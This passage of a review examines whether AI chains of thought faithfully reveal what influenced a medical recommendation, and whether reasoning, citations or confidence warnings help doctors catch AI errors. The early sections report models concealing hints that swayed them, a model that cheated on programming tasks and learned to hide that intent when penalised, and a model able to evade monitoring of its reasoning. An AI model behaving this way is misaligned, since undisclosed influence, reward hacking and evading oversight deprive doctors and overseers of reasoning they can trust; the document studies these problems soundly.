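All thirty models disclosed wrong hints more often than correct ones in their reasoning, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because a model given a correct hint could have solved the question on a second attempt without using it. The gap fell to 19 points when the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right unaided. In Afolabi and colleagues' study, Claude likewise mentioned half of the wrong hints and none of the correct ones.

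These rates depend on who does the scoring. Claude Opus 4.8 and the much older Claude 3 Opus scored the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts, and the older model rated far fewer of them faithful. They also differed on the insulin case. One found that the answer depended on the leaked code, and the other found that the model being tested had argued against using it. Redwood also failed to reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1. Several teams have found that models often omit what swayed them, but no single percentage deserves much confidence.

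### Influence without a mention

A hint can affect the reasoning without appearing in it. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues studied this by cutting off a chain of thought at various points and having the model continue from there. Linzmayer and Elhadad applied the method to 40 of R1-14B's chains that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the added sentence. They removed that sentence from each question, gave the model the question with the first part of the original chain, and had it finish the chain 30 times.

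The more of the old reasoning the model received, the more often it reached the wrong answer. If the influence had worked only through the added sentence, the model should have gone back to its usual answer. After a false clinical claim, the typical chain gave the wrong answer a 50% chance about a third of the way through, and after a bare assertion, almost three-quarters of the way through. The researchers had no ordinary chains to compare, so the later rise could reflect when models normally commit to an answer.

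So the chain helped produce the answer, even though it left out why the reasoning favored that answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue on similar grounds that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In one of their examples, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that must be kept clear, which let it justify the hinted answer. In another, the model skipped options it would normally have considered.

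Whether such text counts as faithful depends partly on the definition. A doctor who knows the subject well can sometimes see that an argument is strained or that an obvious alternative is missing, but she still couldn't learn from the text where the bias came from. Many medical researchers expect the text to reveal more. In *CoT Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that 16 of the 42 medical AI papers they surveyed treated chain of thought as a way to interpret a model.

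### When the task requires written reasoning

Some researchers think the results of hint tests are too pessimistic because the hints are so easy to use. A model can copy "the answer is B" without writing out any reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, rather than as the model's account of itself. Its experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) suggest that the chain might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model.

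To test this idea, researchers disguise the hint so that the model has to calculate it. An invented example is "the answer is the remainder when 7 × 23 is divided by 4, counting A as 0", which gives B. Real versions can be much harder. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports that models followed simple hints without disclosing them 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose the same option with no hint. GPT-5.5 had the highest figure. When the hints were complex, the models hardly followed them. This supports the scratchpad view less than it first appears to, because a model that ignores a hint has nothing to disclose.

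*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) extends the experiment to eleven models and several ways of disguising the hint. Under every disguise, each model followed the hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time, even when it could have worked out the hint without writing anything. The point at which a hint became too hard to use silently differed between models, so a task that forces one model to write out its working may be easy for a stronger one. Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Gemini 4 Argon* describes a similar limit in Google's newest model, which can often evade monitoring of its reasoning but performs worse on hard tasks when it does so. The argument is still contested, and *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) disputes it in its title.

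If the scratchpad view is right, how much a doctor can learn from a chain of thought depends on the kind of error. Suppose the record gives a patient's weight as 85 kg instead of 58 kg, and the model has to estimate kidney function from age, weight and a blood test before working out a drug dose. The wrong weight will probably be visible in the working. A wrong diagnosis in the record is more like a simple hint, because the model can adopt it without any calculation.

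### How training can reduce disclosure

A developer can train a model not to mention a behaviour in its reasoning, but the behaviour may continue. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, showed this with an OpenAI model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it planned to. When they penalised it for such statements, it learned to leave them out but still cheated. They advise developers against putting strong training pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

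The experiment was not about medicine, but a company selling medical software could get a similar result by accident. Its reviewers might mark down explanations that rely on an earlier doctor's opinion, because a good explanation should cite the patient's findings. Training on those marks could produce a model that relies less on earlier opinions, or one that relies on them as much as before but cites only the findings. The explanations would look better in both cases, so the company would need hint tests to tell which had happened. Linzmayer and Elhadad similarly suggest that anyone who trains a model to resist misleading context should check whether the training also suppresses disclosure.

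### A mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter

Suppose again that the woman with the eye mass came with a letter that wrongly diagnosed carcinoma, and that the AI system makes the same diagnosis without mentioning the letter. Judging by the hint tests, the omission would be weak evidence that the letter had no effect.

The system wouldn't necessarily be wrong to follow the letter. The referring doctor had examined the patient, and a good colleague would weigh her opinion too. But the hospital doctor may mistake the letter and the recommendation for two independent opinions. If two diagnoses are equally likely, and the referring doctor and the system are each right 80% of the time, then a diagnosis they reach independently and agree on is right 94% of the time. If the system has copied the letter, the chance is still 80%.

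The experiments put the misleading sentence at the end of a short exam question, where it was hard to miss, and none used real referral letters. A real letter may be one document among dozens, and it would usually give reasons as well as a conclusion, which might make a model more likely to repeat them in its reply. The rate of undisclosed influence in a hospital could therefore be higher or lower than in the tests.

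A doctor who suspects that a letter has swayed the system can run a rough hint test by removing the letter and asking again a few times. Software could do this automatically and show her whether the recommendation changes. But Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that staff can copy a diagnostic error from one progress note to the next until it reads like confirmed history. Removing the letter would then make little difference, because the same error would still be in the notes.

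## Whether doctors catch more errors when they see the reasoning

When an AI system's recommendation is wrong, its stated reasons might help a doctor catch the mistake or persuade her to accept it. Researchers have tested this by giving doctors advice with and without reasons. The results conflict, partly because the experiments measured different things and partly because most included few wrong recommendations.

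### Early experiments on prescribing

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients in vignettes. Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair one (0.5) or a poor one (0). Each clinician answered 17 questions, five without advice. The other 12 came with recommendations the researchers had made up, a third of them wrong. Below each recommendation, the screen listed four reasonable alternatives.

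Some recommendations had no explanation. Others came with a feature-based explanation, which highlighted four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction, or with prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. Some came with a placebo explanation, which was just a statement that the recommendations were based on the patient's diagnostic codes. The table shows the clinicians' average scores.

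| Explanation | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| **Placebo** | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| **Feature-based** | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| **Prescribing rules** | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians averaged 0.357 without any advice, 0.298 with wrong advice and no explanation, and 0.262 with wrong advice and a feature-based explanation. Only the last combination scored significantly below the average without advice, but the difference between 0.298 and 0.262 is within the margin of error. The study is therefore better evidence that explanations failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice than that they made it more harmful.

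Correct advice didn't help much either. The made-up system would have scored 0.667 on its own, but clinicians who saw its correct recommendations averaged only 0.384. Many seem to have ignored the advice. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. Clinicians who were more familiar with it also tended to be more confident and score lower.

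Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, found that adding explanations to an AI system's suggested doses made no difference to how far doctors shifted their prescriptions. In the study, 86 intensive care doctors set doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. For some patients they saw the AI system's suggested doses, and for others they also saw which inputs had most influenced the suggestion. Compared with the doses set by doctors who saw no suggestion, fluid doses shifted by an average of 90 mL an hour with the suggestion alone and 85 mL an hour with the explanation. The shift in the other drug was the same with and without an explanation.

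Because there is no agreed right dose for these patients, the study measured how much the suggestions influenced doctors, not whether the doctors chose correctly. The doctors took 79 seconds per patient with the plain suggestion and 83 seconds with the explanation, so they may have barely read the explanation. Some commented that the inputs it listed did not seem physiologically plausible. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow explained advice, which is a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on asking doctors whether explanations help them.

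### The radiology trial

In late 2025, Spitzer and colleagues tested the kind of text that a chatbot writes, which the other two experiments did not use. Their 101 American radiologists had an average of almost 14 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients online from a short description and one or two scans, typing an answer instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI, 24 to see only GPT-4's diagnosis, 30 to see its ranked list of five possible diagnoses, and 23 to see its step-by-step explanation.

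Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI, 7.2 points higher than the group that saw only the diagnosis, and 9.7 points higher than the group that saw the ranked list. Compared with no AI, the diagnosis alone raised accuracy by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. The 7.2-point difference is the relevant measure of whether showing reasons helps. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the true benefit could be almost nothing or about twice as large.

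Spitzer and colleagues think the explanations helped radiologists judge when GPT-4 was wrong, and the trial's figures on adherence can be used to check this. The researchers also graded the explanations, including the brief reasons that often came with a bare diagnosis.

| | Bare diagnosis | Ranked list (top entry) | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cases GPT-4 got right** | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
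| **Adherence: right diagnosis, correct explanation** | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| **Adherence: right diagnosis, incorrect explanation** | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| **Adherence: wrong diagnosis, correct explanation** | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| **Adherence: wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation** | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step text followed 30.4% of its wrong diagnoses, and those who saw only its answer followed 30.6%, so the text didn't noticeably help them spot errors. The trial is too small to rule out a moderate benefit, though. GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the step-by-step cases, so the 23 radiologists who read the text made 92 decisions about wrong diagnoses. The margin of error on the difference is at least 12 percentage points either way.

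A simpler explanation for much of the advantage is that GPT-4 was more accurate when prompted to explain step by step, getting 80% of cases right compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The radiologists followed right diagnoses about nine times in ten, so this 5-point gap could account for up to roughly 4.5 of the 7.2 points. The effect was probably smaller, since some radiologists shown a wrong diagnosis without an explanation would have got the case right anyway. The rest of the advantage could reflect a greater readiness to follow right diagnoses, or chance differences between two groups of about two dozen people.

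The radiologists' response to incorrect explanations is also hard to reconcile with careful checking. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its step-by-step explanation was incorrect, they followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, slightly more than when the explanation was correct. In the other two groups, adherence was 9 to 13 percentage points lower when the explanation was incorrect. These comparisons are rough because they involve different patients. A radiologist who recognises a disease on the scan also has no reason to abandon the diagnosis because the explanation is flawed, but in that case her own reading of the scan protects the patient and the explanation adds little.

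The ranked list did much worse than the step-by-step text when the AI was wrong. Radiologists followed the list's top entry in 63% to 80% of the cases where that entry was wrong. In three of the seven wrong cases, the right diagnosis was second on the list. The gap between the formats is too large to dismiss as chance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the list also gave a short justification for each diagnosis and was slightly longer on average than the step-by-step text. The AI's errors also differed between the two formats. For the woman with the eye mass, the list put metastatic carcinoma first, a mistake that some radiologists might have made on their own.

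### Allowing for the difference in GPT-4's accuracy

Spitzer and colleagues tried two ways of separating the effect of the explanations from the quality of the diagnoses. One was a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in each case. After this adjustment, radiologists' odds of answering correctly were about 1.7 times as high with the step-by-step text as with the bare diagnosis (P = 0.016). This supports the researchers' view, but the adjustment treats a right diagnosis as equally helpful in every case. If the step-by-step prompt happened to produce right diagnoses for patients whom radiologists find difficult, those diagnoses helped more than the adjustment accounts for.

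The other analysis included only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In these cases, the step-by-step text had no significant effect. The paper's sentence reporting the percentages contradicts itself, but the most likely reading is that radiologists got 77.6% right without AI, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, 94.0% with the step-by-step text and 95.8% with the ranked list. Those percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases.

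This analysis could easily miss a real benefit because it had so few cases and the scores were so close to 100%. The researchers also point out that it leaves out the cases in which AI support made the most difference. Still, the ranked list did as well as the step-by-step text when both gave advice of the same quality, which suggests that wrong top entries were a large part of why the list did poorly overall.

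The advantage over the bare diagnosis also depended on what else the researchers adjusted for. When they adjusted for the radiologists' experience, technical skills and familiarity with AI, it stayed at about 7 points but was no longer significant at the usual 5% level (P = 0.081). When they instead adjusted for decision time and for the length of the AI's text and the radiologists' answers, it shrank to 2.5 points. This last adjustment may remove part of the real effect, because a step-by-step explanation differs from a bare diagnosis partly in its length.

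The trial gives hospitals a reason to choose the step-by-step prompt over the other two for GPT-4. It is much weaker evidence that radiologists did better because they caught more errors. To test that, researchers would have to give every doctor the same diagnosis and vary only the text around it.

### The dermatology study

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with photographs of skin diseases. Its lead author is Xuhai Xu, and its team is separate from the Xu and colleagues who wrote *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

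The study included 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice. Each looked at 12 photographs and entered up to three possible diagnoses per photograph. Most photographs showed one of four conditions: eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea, or a rare skin lymphoma. The researchers built an image classifier whose predictions were right about 79% of the time. Some doctors saw only the classifier's prediction and a confidence level. Others also saw a heat map, three similar images, or a short text written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images.

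In a parallel experiment, 623 members of the public had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The experiment used the same four displays, and the AI system was right about ten of their 12 images. The table shows how much each display changed the share of correct answers, in percentage points. For doctors, it counts only the first diagnosis they entered.

| Display | Doctors | Public | Public, AI right | Public, AI wrong |
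|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction and confidence** | +25.8 | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| **Heat map** | +21.6 | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| **Similar images** | +21.0 | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| **GPT-4V's text** | +17.7 | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The text was the most helpful display for the public and the least helpful for doctors. Zewe reports in an MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians performed best when given only the prediction. The averages support this, but the 8.1-point difference between the bare prediction and the text was not significant, with a confidence interval from 20.7 points worse with the text to 4.4 points better. Only half of the doctors diagnosed the photographs unaided before seeing the AI's advice, or about 19 per display if the researchers split them evenly.

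The text was also an unusual kind of reasoning, because GPT-4V had no part in the prediction. The researchers gave it the photograph and the classifier's label and asked it to explain that diagnosis, whether or not the label was right. The prompt told it to list only criteria it was certain of, but gave it no option to dispute the label. Its explanations therefore resembled the work of Lim and colleagues' hired rhetorician. The result may not apply to explanations written by the model that made the diagnosis.

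One example from the experiment with the public shows how such a text can mislead without inventing anything. The classifier labelled an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's text included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. Xuhai Xu and colleagues say that the texts rarely described signs that weren't there, and more often cited criteria that the photograph met only partly or unclearly. Someone who didn't know how much weight to give asymmetry would not have found the error by comparing the text with the photograph.

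The public's results also show that an explanation can raise accuracy without helping people spot errors. The text made people follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The gains outweighed the losses because the AI was right on 10 of the 12 images. If it had been right only half the time and people had responded in the same way, the text would have lowered their overall accuracy by almost 4 points, and the bare prediction would have lowered it by 3. The improvement in the radiology trial could have happened in a similar way, since GPT-4 was also right in most of those cases.

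The text did have one benefit. Confidence and accuracy were moderately correlated among doctors who saw it (r = 0.49), but almost unrelated without AI (r = 0.08). The two also stayed aligned when the AI was wrong, whereas the other displays made them less aligned. This could protect patients if unsure doctors ask a dermatologist for a second opinion. However, the correlation seems to compare doctors with one another. If so, it shows that more confident doctors were more accurate, but not that a doctor could tell which of her own diagnoses were wrong.

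### How much harm wrong advice could do

Xuhai Xu and colleagues report that when the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy changed by no more than about 2 percentage points, whichever display they saw. The researchers suggest that medical expertise works as a "cognitive firewall" that makes doctors resilient to the AI's errors.

But the doctors' accuracy couldn't have fallen much, because working alone they put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. A photograph without a history or an examination is a poor basis for a diagnosis, and the researchers had chosen conditions that doctors find difficult. Each doctor saw about 2.5 photographs with a wrong prediction. At their usual rate, they would have diagnosed about 0.3 of those correctly unaided, so most doctors had no correct answer that the AI could have changed to a wrong one. If a doctor replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the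 AI's wrong diagnosis, this didn't count as harm in the study because her accuracy stayed the same.

The study's measure of deference has a similar weakness. Participants count as deferential if all their correct answers were on images that the AI also got right. A doctor who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would still usually count as deferential, because she would have about a three in four chance of being wrong on every image the AI mislabelled. The measure makes more sense for the public, who were right about 70% of the time unaided.

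The researchers also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, which is a fairer test of expertise than comparing doctors with the public on different tasks. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than doctors, a small but significant difference. Other evidence suggests that doctors don't reliably resist wrong advice about skin conditions. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice on a dermatology problem.

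Counting how often doctors switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis after seeing it would settle this more directly, because it would capture deference even in doctors whose first answer was also wrong. The radiology trial reported a measure closer to this. Doctors failed to catch about three in ten wrong diagnoses when the AI gave its diagnosis alone or with step-by-step reasoning.

### Before or after the doctor's own diagnosis

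The dermatology study also tested when doctors should see the AI's advice. Half the participants gave their own diagnosis first, then saw the prediction and could change their answer. The other half saw the prediction from the start, then reconsidered their answer after the prediction disappeared from the screen.

Final accuracy was about the same in both orders. For doctors, the difference was 2 percentage points and not significant. The researchers still favour letting doctors go first, because more participants were deferential when the AI went first. Among doctors, the largest increase in the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points, in the group that read GPT-4V's text. Adjusting for the doctors' backgrounds and other factors reduced the increase to 12 points, which was no longer significant. The measure also has the weakness already described, so this is only weak evidence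 that early explanations anchor doctors.

Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary evidence from research on older diagnostic software, in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors formed their first hypotheses but had little effect afterwards. The two findings are compatible if early advice has more influence. It would then help more when right and do more damage when wrong, so the better order would depend on how the system's accuracy compares with the doctor's.

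A doctor who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the system's answer at least knows whether the two agree independently. If she sees its answer first, her agreement is less useful as a second opinion, just as the system's would be if it had copied a referral letter. But committing first takes time, and it is a weak safeguard when the doctor has little chance of being right, as with these photographs. Zewe describes a variation in which the doctor gives a hypothesis and the system then points out other conditions to consider. That might catch omissions without replacing the doctor's judgement, though the study did not test it.

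### Doctors with training in AI

Even doctors trained in AI literacy scored lower on diagnostic reasoning when the AI advice available to them contained errors, in a trial by Qazi and colleagues summarised by NEJM Clinician. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the advice for one of the two groups. That group scored 73.3% on a composite measure of diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group whose advice was free of errors.

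The drop of 11.6 percentage points may understate the effect of reading bad advice, because only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the drop among those who consulted it would be about 17 points. Even after the course, doctors evidently missed some of the errors, although they could choose whether to read the advice and knew that such tools make mistakes. A later trial tested whether warnings would help.

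The trial can't show whether ChatGPT's explanations made the errors easier or harder to see, because no group received the same wrong diagnoses without the explanations. There was also no group without AI, so the 11.6 points measure the difference between good and bad advice, not the harm of bad advice compared with none. Planted errors might also clash with the rest of the text, whereas a model's own mistake usually comes with an argument that supports it.

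### What would reconcile the results

Some of the disagreement disappears when right and wrong recommendations are counted separately. An explanation that makes doctors follow a system more often will look helpful in a trial where the system is right 80% of the time, as in the radiology study, and harmful in an analysis of only the system's errors, as in the antidepressant study. None of these studies has clearly shown that adding a language model's reasoning to its advice makes doctors follow right advice more and wrong advice less.

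The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from specialists looking at images. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed moles and melanomas with an AI system's prediction alone and with both the prediction and an explanation. Adding the explanation raised their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to finding melanomas and to recognising harmless moles, from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013). Individually, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

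These dermatologists could probably judge the explanations better than the primary care doctors in Xuhai Xu and colleagues' study. An earlier paper on explanations of this type, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, describes them as precise and specific to the field, and reports that they closely matched the explanations dermatologists gave. A specialist can check a mole for the feature an explanation names and knows what it implies, whereas a doctor without that training may see the feature but not know whether it is decisive.

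Most of Jacobs and colleagues' participants were psychiatrists, and the explanations didn't protect them from wrong recommendations, so expertise can't be the only factor. The content of the explanations may have mattered too. In one vignette, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease, which makes the drug a poor choice. A feature-based explanation lists facts that contributed to the recommendation, so a clinician could read it without being reminded of the heart disease. The prescribing rules included reasons to avoid drugs as well as to use them, and wrong advice did the least damage in the group that saw those rules. The differences between the explanations were too small to be sure of, but they fit the idea that doctors need to see the reasons against a recommendation.

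That could also explain why doctors find it hard to catch an error by reading an argument for it. GPT-4's list for the woman with the eye mass, for example, left out her years of blindness. A text that listed the findings that don't fit the diagnosis would give the doctor something to investigate. Xuhai Xu and colleagues suggest that systems should show conflicting features when the doctor's first diagnosis differs from the AI's, but they did not test this.

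Doctors' confidence is a poor guide to whether explanations improve their decisions. In the earlier melanoma paper, explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and trust compared with predictions alone, but according to Xuhai Xu and colleagues, the paper found no significant difference in accuracy. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that recommends insulin doses with explanations. Junior clinicians chose better doses with its help and senior clinicians' choices hardly changed, but both groups became more confident.

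Another reason for caution is that He and colleagues had experts review those explanations repeatedly, and added constraints until the panel agreed that they fitted medical common sense. The constraints applied only to the calculation of the explanations, not to the model that chose the dose. They could remove misleading noise, but they could also hide a strange reason that a doctor would have wanted to see.

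A decisive trial would give three groups of doctors the same recommendations. The first group would also see the model's own reasoning, the second would see a text of similar length that gives no reasons, and the third would see only the recommendations.

A trial would also need many more wrong recommendations. Suppose doctors follow 30% of wrong diagnoses when they see no reasons and 20% when they see them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 290 decisions on wrong diagnoses in each group, roughly three times as many as the radiology trial had with the step-by-step text. If each doctor saw four wrong diagnoses, each group would need at least 73 doctors. If ten of the 20 recommendations were wrong, 29 doctors per group would be enough, but doctors who noticed how often the system was wrong would soon stop trusting it, and would check it more carefully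 than they would a system in their own hospital that is usually right.

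## Whether citations and reliability warnings work better than reasoning

Besides its reasoning, a system can show a doctor the sources for a recommendation, or an estimate of how likely the recommendation is to be wrong. Researchers have tested both with doctors, but no published trial seems to have compared either directly with stated reasoning.

### What a citation lets a doctor check

A cited guideline exists independently of the model. A doctor can open it to check whether it recommends the dose on her screen, and a pharmacist can repeat the check against the same text. They can't check a reasoning step this way, because the only record of it is the text the model produced.

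A model that writes references from memory can invent them. Systems that first search a library and give the model the results avoid most of that problem, but the answer may still not follow from the source. Accurately cited advice can also be wrong for a particular patient. For example, the sepsis guideline's fluid dose could be dangerous for someone with heart failure.

A cited passage may not have influenced the answer, but this matters less than it does for stated reasoning, because the doctor can still read the passage to check whether it supports the treatment.

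In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians assessed how two OpenAI models and OpenEvidence answered complex medical dilemmas. Their satisfaction with the answers correlated only weakly with objective measures of citation quality.

### The CORA study

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested what doctors do with citations. They built CORA, a system that draws on a library to answer dermatology questions. For exam questions, the library held 72 European guidelines and a standard textbook.

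One language model plans the search, retrieves 50 passages and judges whether they contain enough to answer the question. If they don't, it notes what is missing, rewords the search and tries again, for up to three rounds. A ranking program then picks the ten best passages for another model, which is instructed to answer only from those passages and to list the ones it used. The answering model in the study was Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model.

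Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions. The physicians first answered each question unaided, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with no argument connecting the two. They marked each passage as supporting or not supporting CORA's answer, and could then change their own answers.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and replaced 23 of their 521 right answers with wrong ones.

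The researchers used two measures that count only decisions in which CORA's advice could have changed the outcome. Relative AI reliance is the share of a doctor's errors that she corrects when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of her right answers that she keeps when the advice is wrong.

Relative AI reliance = wrong answers changed to CORA's right answer ÷ wrong answers where CORA was right = 110/171 = 64.3%

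Relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ right answers where CORA was wrong = 31/48 = 64.6%

A doctor who always followed the system would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and one who ignored it would score the reverse. The table shows how both measures varied with how the physicians judged the citations.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
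|---|---|---|
| **Errors corrected when CORA was right** | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| **Right answers kept when CORA was wrong** | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians were much more likely to accept CORA's answer when they thought a citation supported it, whether the answer was right or wrong. Chanda and colleagues conclude that citations, which are meant to encourage scrutiny, can replace it by making a wrong answer look well founded.

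The 34.8% comes from only 23 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%. The whole interval is well below 92.0%, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. But the physicians judged for themselves whether the citations were supportive, after seeing CORA's answer, and the researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have been more likely both to see support and to switch. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which even random citations raised people's stated trust in answers, but those people were not experts.

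### Whether the doctors were wrong to trust the citations

In 219 of the study's decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. CORA was right in 84% of these when the physician judged a citation supportive, and in 67% when she judged none supportive. A citation that seemed supportive was therefore some evidence that CORA was right, but even without one, CORA was right twice as often as the physician.

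The physicians settled 141 of the 219 disagreements correctly. They would have settled 146 correctly if they had followed CORA only when a citation seemed supportive, and 171 if they had always followed it. CORA was right in 87.5% of all the decisions, so the physicians did worse with its help than it did alone. In another 44 decisions, the physicians and CORA were both wrong at first, and none of these ended with the right answer, although the physicians had passages from the library in front of them.

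This is a weak argument for always deferring to such a system. The researchers used only the 45% of questions for which CORA rated the evidence it had found as sufficient. Exam questions also leave out most of what a doctor learns by examining a patient.

The citations' contribution to the gain in accuracy is uncertain because no group saw CORA's answers without citations or reconsidered its own answers without help. Access to the passages raised Llama 4's accuracy on the exam questions by only 1.4 percentage points, so the model could probably answer most of them correctly without the passages. The passages raised its accuracy by 10.9 points on questions from case reports published after its training.

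The study also made checking unusually easy. The physicians had to rate every passage, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. A doctor on a ward can skip the sources. She would also see the name of the guideline or journal, which the researchers hid, and might trust a famous name without reading the passage.

### A warning light built from other models

A warning can tell a doctor which recommendations to check. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial that followed up their earlier trial on planted errors. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

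Both groups could read the same recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a confidence rating for each recommendation, shown with a traffic light.

According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the rating was the average confidence of three models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. One of the three had therefore also given the advice. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

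The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016). This is better evidence of cause and effect than the CORA study because the trial randomly assigned who saw the warnings. But the score combines the list of possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps, so it doesn't directly measure how many more wrong diagnoses the physicians caught. The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues, which matters because a reminder of ChatGPT's overall accuracy is much easier to provide than ratings from three models.

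Testing with planted errors also favours the traffic light, because the rating models have no particular tendency to make the mistake a researcher inserted. When the recommending model makes a mistake itself, the rating models may make it too, because they learned the same misconception or misread the same record.

Suppose ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is 85% and it makes a mistake that the other two models don't share. GPT-5.1 rates the recommendation at 95%, and the other two rate it at 40% and 45%. The average is 60%, so the light is red. If the other two make the same mistake and also give 95%, the light is orange, as it would be for most correct recommendations. Averaging can even hide one model's low rating. Ratings of 99%, 99% and 60% average 86%, which is also orange.

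A misleading record could easily lead the rating models to make the same error. *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that prompts containing an appeal to authority cut several models' average accuracy on text questions from 84.8% to 63.7%. Those averages don't show that the models chose the same wrong answers. But if all three rating models read a referral letter that names a wrong diagnosis, they could agree only because the letter misled them all.

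The rating models' confidence might not fall either. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* found that when the prompt included a misleading cue from an authority, models' average confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Those models were rating their own answers rather than someone else's recommendation, so the result may not fully apply here. A hospital could reduce the risk by giving the rating models the patient's findings without earlier doctors' opinions, but nobody has tested whether that would be enough.

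### Accuracy on similar past cases

A warning can instead show how often the system was right about similar cases. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues compared this with other ways of stating an AI system's reliability in *Beyond Predictions* (2025). Their 272 participants were American adults recruited online, not doctors, and they judged from a short profile whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year.

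The AI system was right for 80% of the 40 people in the main task. To produce the record on similar cases, the researchers trained a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions, to predict where the system would make mistakes. The tree divided people into groups, and the screen showed how often the system had been right about others in the same group.

| What participants saw | Average score |
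|---|---|
| **No AI** | 78.0% |
| **Prediction only** | 79.0% |
| **Prediction and a statement that the AI is 80% accurate** | 79.6% |
| **Prediction and the AI's confidence in it** | 82.5% |
| **Prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar people** | 81.5% |

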